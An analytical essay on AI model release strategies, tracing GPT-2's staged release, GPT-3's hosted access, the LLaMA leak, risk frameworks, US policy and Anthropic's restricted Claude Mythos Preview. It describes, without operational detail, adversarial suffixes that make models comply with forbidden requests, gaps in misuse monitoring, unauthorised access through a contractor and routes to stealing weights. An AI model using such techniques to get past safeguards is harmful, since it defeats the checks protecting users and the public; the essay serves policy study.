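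Zelikman accepted that a copy would probably be online within months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. He defended OpenAI mainly because the stakes were low. He argued that researchers and lawmakers needed practice in deciding what to publish, and that it was better to practice on a "toy example" than on something really dangerous.

The two pieces disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a developer might delay releasing a particularly worrying deceptive technology if it committed to a release date in the near future. OpenAI never named a date, but within nine months it had published everything needed to run GPT-2. Zelikman said he might have supported a delay if he had believed that law and the AI community would catch up within a fixed time.

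### How much GPT-2 can tell us

The lack of observed misuse has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to spammers, as OpenAI partly suggested when it said that misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable. The delay may have helped prevent misuse. Or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing, which is quite possible because the evidence would be ordinary-looking posts that even a good detector misses. I know of no observation from 2019 that distinguishes between these explanations. Comparing the staged release with a full release on the first day would have done so, but nobody ran that comparison.

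The three months between steps allowed enough time for surveys and detection tests, but could reveal only harms that appeared quickly and in the open. Withholding the weights kept a full-size model off the internet for about six months, until the Brown students published theirs. By November other organisations had released larger models, so the last step was more a demonstration than a precaution. OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

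The protection could not have lasted much longer either. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that five years later anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 on a rented machine for $20.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large models and their effects, OpenAI delayed the release because it wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used the nine months fairly well, but it is harder to find signs that anyone outside the field did. In its February announcement, OpenAI had also asked governments to track the spread and abilities of such systems. Willison noted that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the announcement, was still making that recommendation in 2024. By then Clark had also become wary of giving governments powers over AI that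 nobody could later take back.

### GPT-3 as a hosted service

OpenAI announced access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Users reached the model through a website or an API, and OpenAI never released the weights to the public. People had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed their applications. Anyone who wanted to offer the public an app built on GPT-3 also needed approval for the app.

According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It decided on sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could enforce these rules and change them later. The fears were much the same as with GPT-2, mainly disinformation, but this time OpenAI could have acted against a wave of spam after it began.

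Shevlane notes that money was also part of the motive. A company can charge for each use of a model on its own servers, which is difficult once customers have their own copies. OpenAI did not announce plans for another open-weight language model until 2025, a reversal that Lawfare discussed on its podcast.

Shevlane argues for this method by noting that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes a model hands over the information, and with it every use of the tool. Holding back part of the information does not fix this, because any amount that allows the good uses also allows the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could generate any reply, including offensive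 ones, while other users could not run the chatbot at all.

Shevlane thinks GPT-2 had the same flaw. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. He therefore does not count GPT-2 as structured access, which would let people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. He compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

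This requires the model's developer to limit who may use the model and for what, and to prevent users from altering or copying it to escape those limits. For example, a GPT-3 app might be meant to answer only questions about mathematics. The app's developer could place a few examples before each question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss a presidential election, and hope that the model continued the pattern. This barrier is weak, but OpenAI could see what the app sent to GPT-3 and so had a chance of noticing if the app strayed from its purpose. The model's developer can also cap the number of questions each user may ask, which slows copying by distillation.

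Structured access doesn't stop another laboratory from training an equivalent model and publishing it, which is how OpenAI lost control of the timing with GPT-2. It protects against misuse only while the model is more capable than the ones people can download.

### What outside researchers lose

Researchers can examine a published model's weights, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same file. The first version of GPT-3's service only let them send text and read what came back, and they needed permission from the company whose product they wanted to criticise. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises the worry that auditors might expect to lose early access if they published unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

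Shevlane thinks better technology could restore much of what researchers lose. A developer could check a researcher's request and then fine-tune the model for them. A researcher studying the model's inner workings could upload a program, which the developer would run on the weights, sending back only the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. These ideas are sensible, but each lets the developer see what the researcher is looking for and refuse, so an outside body needs to set the terms. Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of research access, or that one independent organisation could host many developers' models under the same rules. Shared hosting would also help university laboratories that cannot afford to run their own secure service.

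He responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in a few companies by arguing that open release lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say in how others use it. He adds that wider availability may mostly help people who are already powerful. For example, an employee can't bring AI surveillance software to work and use it to monitor the boss.

This argument is a good reply to the idea that downloads are a form of democracy. It is a weaker case for leaving the decisions with a company that profits from them, and Shevlane does not present it as one. He wants laws or independent bodies to take over some of those decisions, but neither was in place for GPT-3.

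### ChatGPT and the case for gradual exposure

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-3 discouraged outside developers from building chatbots that would talk about anything. In November 2022 the company released such a chatbot, ChatGPT, which was free and had no waiting list. This extended hosted access from approved applicants to almost anyone with an internet connection.

OpenAI has defended releases like this with a broader version of its argument for GPT-2. It argues that releasing each model as it is developed lets people learn what AI does well and badly, gives institutions a chance to adjust, and lets lawmakers write rules based on real products. Public use also helps the developer find problems that its own staff would have missed. Keeping everything secret until a very powerful system was ready, on this view, would give the world no time to prepare.

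The objection to gradual release is that a successful release also shows competitors what is possible and persuades investors to fund it. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Suppose a public release leads society to start preparing two years earlier, but the resulting race produces a dangerous model three years earlier. Society then has one year less to prepare than without the release. OpenAI's supporters can answer that other companies would have continued anyway, in which case the release shortens that time only slightly. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument that gradual release is safer remains plausible but unproven.

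OpenAI's leaders were thinking about competitors. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, chief executive Sam Altman emailed the board about publishing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or someone else did, and he expected the release to discourage others from publishing models of similar power and to make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email from evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

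## LLaMA, shared with researchers and leaked to everyone

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It let approved applicants download the models' weights, whereas OpenAI had let approved applicants use GPT-3 only on OpenAI's servers. Within about a week the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them.

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and its licence allowed research but not commercial use, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, reported that the 13-billion-weight version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. Meta's researchers hoped that sharing the models would help others make language models more robust and less toxic and biased.

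Researchers, government officials and members of civil society could apply to Meta for access to LLaMA, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. There seems to be no public figure for how many applicants Meta approved. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

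### One copy is enough

A developer that hosts a model can close a dishonest user's account, but it cannot recall the weights once a dishonest recipient has published them. The vetting therefore has to be right about every recipient, and every recipient's computer has to be secure.

It is hard to keep a file from leaking when many people have it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, whether on purpose or through carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 recipients and more than 99% with 500. The 1% is only an illustration, but even at 0.1% each, the chance of a leak among 500 recipients would be 39%.

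Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected such leaks to be frequent because weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and people can share them without being traced. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA would take up about 130 gigabytes and the smallest 14, which fits on a memory stick. They proposed a "research API" instead, much like the deeper access for approved researchers that Shevlane had proposed.

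### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. In the U.S. Senate letter (2023), they called the leak predictable and complained that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

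The senators accepted much of the case for openness, agreeing that outsiders could find and fix weaknesses in open models and that closed development could entrench a few large companies. But they thought that, for now, developers could respond to abuse more effectively if they kept control of their models.

Three months after the leak, they offered little evidence of harm and named no fraud or cyberattack that anyone had committed with LLaMA. They reported that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This showed that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but a swindler could easily write such a note without a language model. The actual uses they cited were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford built from LLaMA and took down after it gave false and troubling answers.

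Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta published its next models, Llama 2, the following month.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Alpaca was one of many models that people made by fine-tuning LLaMA. Others included Vicuna, a general chatbot, and MedAlpaca, for medical questions. Starting from a finished model saves most of the expense, so groups that could never have afforded to train such a model could still adapt one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, whereas anyone could run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

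Meta dropped the researchers-only restriction for Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. The licence still excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticised Meta for calling Llama 2 open source. The distinction matters little for misuse, since criminals are unlikely to respect a licence.

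Meta had business reasons as well as scientific ones. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. Seger and colleagues explain that a company can use outsiders' improvements to its open models in its own products, and that openness helps its reputation. The Llama 2 licence is consistent with this, because it let small companies build on the model while keeping it from Meta's largest competitors.

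The leak did not force Meta to release Llama 2, a new model that the company could have kept on its servers, though it may have made restrictions look futile. Meta's flagship line has since moved from Llama to Muse Spark, which Axios reported on in April 2026.

### What open weights offer

The argument that open weights allow more scrutiny comes from open-source software, where thousands of outsiders can find faults that the original programmers missed. Seger and colleagues accept that outsiders are especially useful for finding complex safety problems in AI, some of which only appear after fine-tuning, but think developers can get much of this help without publishing weights. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in API credit as prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed anything its own testers had not found. Outsiders may have little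 to add, or they may need more access than a chat window to add much.

Some research requires access to a model's weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists work on watermarks for AI-generated text and on fine-tuning with less computing power. Scientists who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, may also need a model without safety filters.

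Researchers sometimes need more than the weights, however. To trace the source of a model's biases, they also need its training data, which developers of open models often withhold. Seger and colleagues add that many academics lack the computing power to run the largest models, and that methods for studying a model's inner workings were still too immature in 2023 to use on models that large.

Open models let businesses keep their data private, depend less on a single supplier, and decide for themselves which answers are acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when many products rely on the same model, they may all fail together. They compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws, which affected huge numbers of computers because so many used similar processors. Open models make it easier to build varied products, though a very popular open model could create the same problem.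 The proposal to keep advanced AI in one government-led project also raises the wider question of who should hold power over AI.

The benefits and dangers of openness can come from the same piece of research. Researchers used Vicuna and Llama 2 to develop a way to generate strings of characters that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, make a model comply with it. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Kapoor and colleagues count this as safety research that open weights made possible, while Seger and colleagues cite it as an example of how publishing one model can expose others to attack. Both are right, but whether the discovery did more good than harm depends on whether developers could fix the weakness faster than attackers could exploit it.

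### When a model is too dangerous to open

Seger and colleagues argue that this race between attack and defence usually favours defenders in ordinary software, but may favour attackers in AI. Attackers would probably find many software faults anyway, so they learn little from publication, while defenders can often write a complete fix and send it out as an automatic update. Developers understand the faults of AI models less well, and often repair them only partly.

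Users' incentives to update also differ. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something the model could do, so a user who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues thought that open-source development had brought large net benefits so far and that existing models were arguably below the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to open, at least until society had better defences. They were particularly worried about models helping with biological weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure.

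They suggested that developers first offer a model in stages through an API and watch how people use it. If a developer has to keep adding safeguards to prevent harm, that is a strong sign that people would misuse an open version, since they could remove the safeguards. This is a better test than GPT-2's staged release because the developer can still withdraw the model.

### Marginal risk in six steps

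Kapoor and colleagues replied to warnings of this kind by asking how much open models add to existing dangers. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open models, but the question is fair regardless. Their framework for answering it has six steps. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, including Hazell's study of using language models for spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient).

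| Step | What the analyst works out | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the phishing study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, with what resources, and how | Clear: criminals with little skill plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the overall harm |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops such attacks | Missing: little on how well email services and operating systems block scams |
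| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | Missing: no analysis of whether open models help scammers get past those defences |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could cope with the addition | Partial: discusses AI-based defences, but not whether anyone needs them |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Missing: for example, it does not ask whether writing scams was already cheap |

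How much risk a model adds can depend on the alternative it is compared with. The added risk is large if the alternative is writing scam emails by hand. A criminal who took ten minutes to write each personalised email would write 48 in an eight-hour day. If filters stopped 99% of them and one in 50 of the rest succeeded, he would find a victim about once every 100 days. At the same rates, with a model that wrote 10,000 emails for a cent each, he would find two victims for $100.

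Compared with a hosted chatbot, the leaked model may add close to zero risk. A polite email about an unpaid invoice looks harmless, so a hosted model will often write one for a criminal. The developer might still notice an account that wrote 10,000 of them, which is an advantage of hosting. Better filters would help in either case. If they stopped 99.99% of the emails instead of 99%, the 10,000 emails would bring an average of 0.02 victims, about twice what the criminal managed in a day by hand.

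Of the seven studies, only the one on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse completed all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but is not enough to show that open models increase the risk.

In their own assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of criminals finding software flaws automatically, partly because free tools for this already existed and defenders could use AI too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, and many of these programs ran on a laptop or phone. Once someone had shared a fine-tuned version, people with no expertise could use it. Because the base models were already widely available, they recommended acting against the fine-tuned versions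 and the sites that spread the images.

They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take power from humans, so their findings cover misuse but not loss of control.

The main disagreement with Seger and colleagues is about what to do before there is evidence of harm. A developer who waits for proof may get it only after publishing something that can't be withdrawn. But if suspicion alone were enough to stop a release, almost any capable model would stay closed, including to everyone who would have used it well. Seger and colleagues therefore place most weight on testing before release, including tests of what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

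### The US government decides to monitor

President Biden had ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, conducted it and received 332 public comments. NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act. It chose monitoring in its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July.

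The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It judged that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find online. It thought phishing and similar deception might add the most to cyber risk in the near term. It also mentioned that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, a more serious case than any in the senators' letter.

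NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict access if the risks became serious enough. One sign to track was how long open models took to match the best closed ones, since that delay is roughly the time available to prepare. The plan was sensible given the evidence in 2024, but it depended on the government being able to act quickly. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models.

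The agency's study also largely excluded one of the best-documented harms of open weights. The order covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights, and the agency set its cut-off at 10 billion, but people were using much smaller models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

### When small steps add up

NTIA defines a future open model's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond closed models, other technologies and the open models already released. Each release therefore raises the baseline for the next one. OpenAI's comparisons between sizes of GPT-2 had the same weakness. If every new model enables 10% more people to carry out some attack, and developers consider 10% acceptable each time, almost seven times as many people can carry it out after 20 releases.

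NTIA partly anticipated this when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. A more complete answer would also measure each model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2022, and limit the total increase. Comparing a model with existing systems would show what one developer's choice changes, while comparing it with the fixed baseline would show when governments or email providers need to strengthen defences whatever that developer does.

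A comparison made on release day also leaves out what users later do to the model. Tse and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can bypass its safeguards. They want developers to set explicit triggers for new evaluations and to reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. An open model was unlikely to do that when Meta released Llama 2, but the models in the 2026 dispute over open weights are much closer to the frontier.

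## Claude Mythos Preview, given to about fifty organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first, and called the arrangement Project Glasswing.

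Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

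This was vetted access to a hosted model. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic ran automated monitors for misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, the monitors did not block anything, because blocking would have hindered legitimate defenders. Anthropic planned to block the most dangerous requests in any similarly skilled model it released to the public. The partners therefore had fewer safeguards than the public would get, much like the fifty insiders compared earlier with ten thousand customers.

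Anthropic also noted that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It chose to restrict access, and other developers with a similar model might choose differently.

### How well it could attack

Earlier Claude models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

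Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a standard test of 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of them, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the "sandbox" that confines a web page's code, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

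Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This matters for misuse because the model enables attacks by people who have the motive but lack the skill.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network. Going from first exploration to full control of the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged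 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic set for partners once their free use ran out, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the split between input and output. Even with seven failures in every ten attempts, a successful attack would cost at most about $42,000, which a criminal group could afford.

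However, the simulated network was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a way into their network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second network, which simulated industrial equipment.

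*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the 32-step network could be luck, since a model with a steady 45% success rate would produce either result fairly often. Finishing the industrial network for the first time is better evidence of progress.

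### The case for a head start

Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software to make it crash. When fuzzers first appeared, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did. But defenders now routinely use them to find flaws before anyone else, and the researchers expect language models to end up helping defenders more than attackers too. The danger is that attackers may benefit more during the transition. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first is meant to shorten that period.

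The argument holds only if attackers lack an equal tool for long enough, defenders repair flaws faster than they pile up, and the people who can make those repairs have access.

Defenders must also repair the flaws that attackers would use. In the Firefox test, nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, wherever the model had started looking. If attackers' models also tend to exploit the same few flaws, fixing those could stop many attacks. But when Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview found others to exploit and still outperformed the older models. An attacker needs only one way in, so repairing 90% of a program's flaws may reduce the risk by much less than 90%.

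### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

Some other developers were already close to matching Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May the AI Security Institute had found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be well ahead of its forecasts. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

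The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview ever had much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a fantastic public-relations move and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that many public models can already find large numbers of them. Its strongest evidence of a large improvement is on exploits, where Mythos Preview had 181 successes in 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 had almost none. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but it may also have searched harder the second time.

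If Schneier is right about finding flaws, defenders could have found many of the same flaws with public models. In that case, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone else mattered more than giving it to Glasswing's partners, because attackers without access had to do more of the work of building exploits themselves.

In its post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The following week, before its rivals had caught up, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted users. Access to a model of this class had been limited to selected organisations for about two months. An attacker who wanted a model without safeguards would have had to wait longer, until open-weight models such as Kimi K3 caught up.

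### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

After about six weeks, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The report gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

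Anthropic searched open-source software itself, and more is public about that work. It sends some of the suspected flaws to outside security firms and reports the ones they confirm to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It sends others to the maintainers unchecked. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

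| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

Repairs sped up, but reports grew faster, and the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled. In May Anthropic said repairs were few partly because its reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation is now weaker, because even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still lack a known repair more than five months later.

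The situation is probably somewhat better than the table suggests, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports turn out to be wrong. The suspected flaws include every crash or hypothesis the models produced, before anyone checked them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, though they judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real.

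People were the bottleneck, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design and test a repair. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but that average can only include repaired flaws.

In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own software, over twenty times the 97 repairs in open-source projects. The companies' flaws may have been less serious, however. Paying more people to repair open-source software might therefore have done more for security than a stronger model for finding flaws in it.

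In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had repaired 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard gave a total of 421 repairs, but its detailed list included 202. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, but his figures are a reason to treat Anthropic's totals as rough.

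Schneier's complaint about the lack of detail is harder to settle. Anthropic can't publish an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust for months. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it plans to report, so people can later check that it didn't invent or alter the details.

A repair also has to be installed on the machines that run the software. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits while many users still had the old version. Producing repairs faster can therefore increase the danger for people who are slow to install them.

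### The defenders who were left out

Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have access. CISA is the main US agency for civilian cyber defence and helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. The National Security Agency, which conducts espionage and defends government systems, was already using the model. A Commerce Department centre that tests AI was reportedly using it too.

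Axios did not establish why CISA was not among the organisations given the model. Anthropic had briefed the agency about it. CISA was poorly placed to press for access because it had lost more than a third of its staff and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA got full access about two months after the launch. A US official said the White House had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model. An organisation can't make much use of early access without staff or instructions.

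Anthropic's own choices left other gaps. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, partly to cover industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had no access during the first eight weeks of a lead that lasted about nine weeks.

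Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. That is too many for access to stay limited to a small group. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into an expanded verification programme, which has three levels of access and accepts applications from security professionals.

### The outsiders who got in

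On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They belonged to a group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

They had used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They said they had not used it for hacking, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that they had been building simple websites. Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that its own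 systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

Anthropic was monitoring for hacking, so someone building a simple website was unlikely to trigger an alert. Recognising an outsider requires checking who is using the model as well as what they use it for. The public learned of the intrusion from journalists, which suggests that Anthropic had missed it, though the company may have known more than it disclosed.

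David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people inside the partner companies probably had access. The number of organisations doesn't show how many people can use a model. If 100 people at each of 50 organisations can use it, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion is 39%. With 200 organisations, it is 86%.

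These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't account for how the outsiders actually got access. They got it through a company that worked for Anthropic, not through a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. A developer that wants to limit access to a model to a small group has to count its contractors too.

Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get the model, China must already have it. That does not follow, because the group had help from someone with a contractor's access, but the worry is reasonable. Concerns about Chinese access to Mythos were among the reported reasons for the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's newer models in June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

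The intrusion did much less damage than the LLaMA leak. The outsiders could use Mythos Preview but did not, as far as anyone has reported, obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights would escape all these controls. The best-known study of how to prevent such theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, breaking into the building and exploiting unknown software flaws.

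They also defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of thief:

| Security level | Thief it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The RAND researchers recommended that developers start by keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up a programme against insider threats. They judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, which would take years of work and help from governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses similar doubts.

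Having fewer customers does not by itself make the weights harder to steal. The number of places that hold a copy and the number of people who can reach it matter more. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Each additional host is another place to protect, although these companies may have better security than a young AI developer.

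Ordinary mistakes can defeat good technical defences. Before the launch, a draft announcement of Mythos leaked because of human error and a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The leak exposed only text, but Anthropic also holds records of software flaws that would be almost as useful to an attacker as the model. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 4,000 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after the firms' review. Some were already known, but the rest are ways into widely used software.

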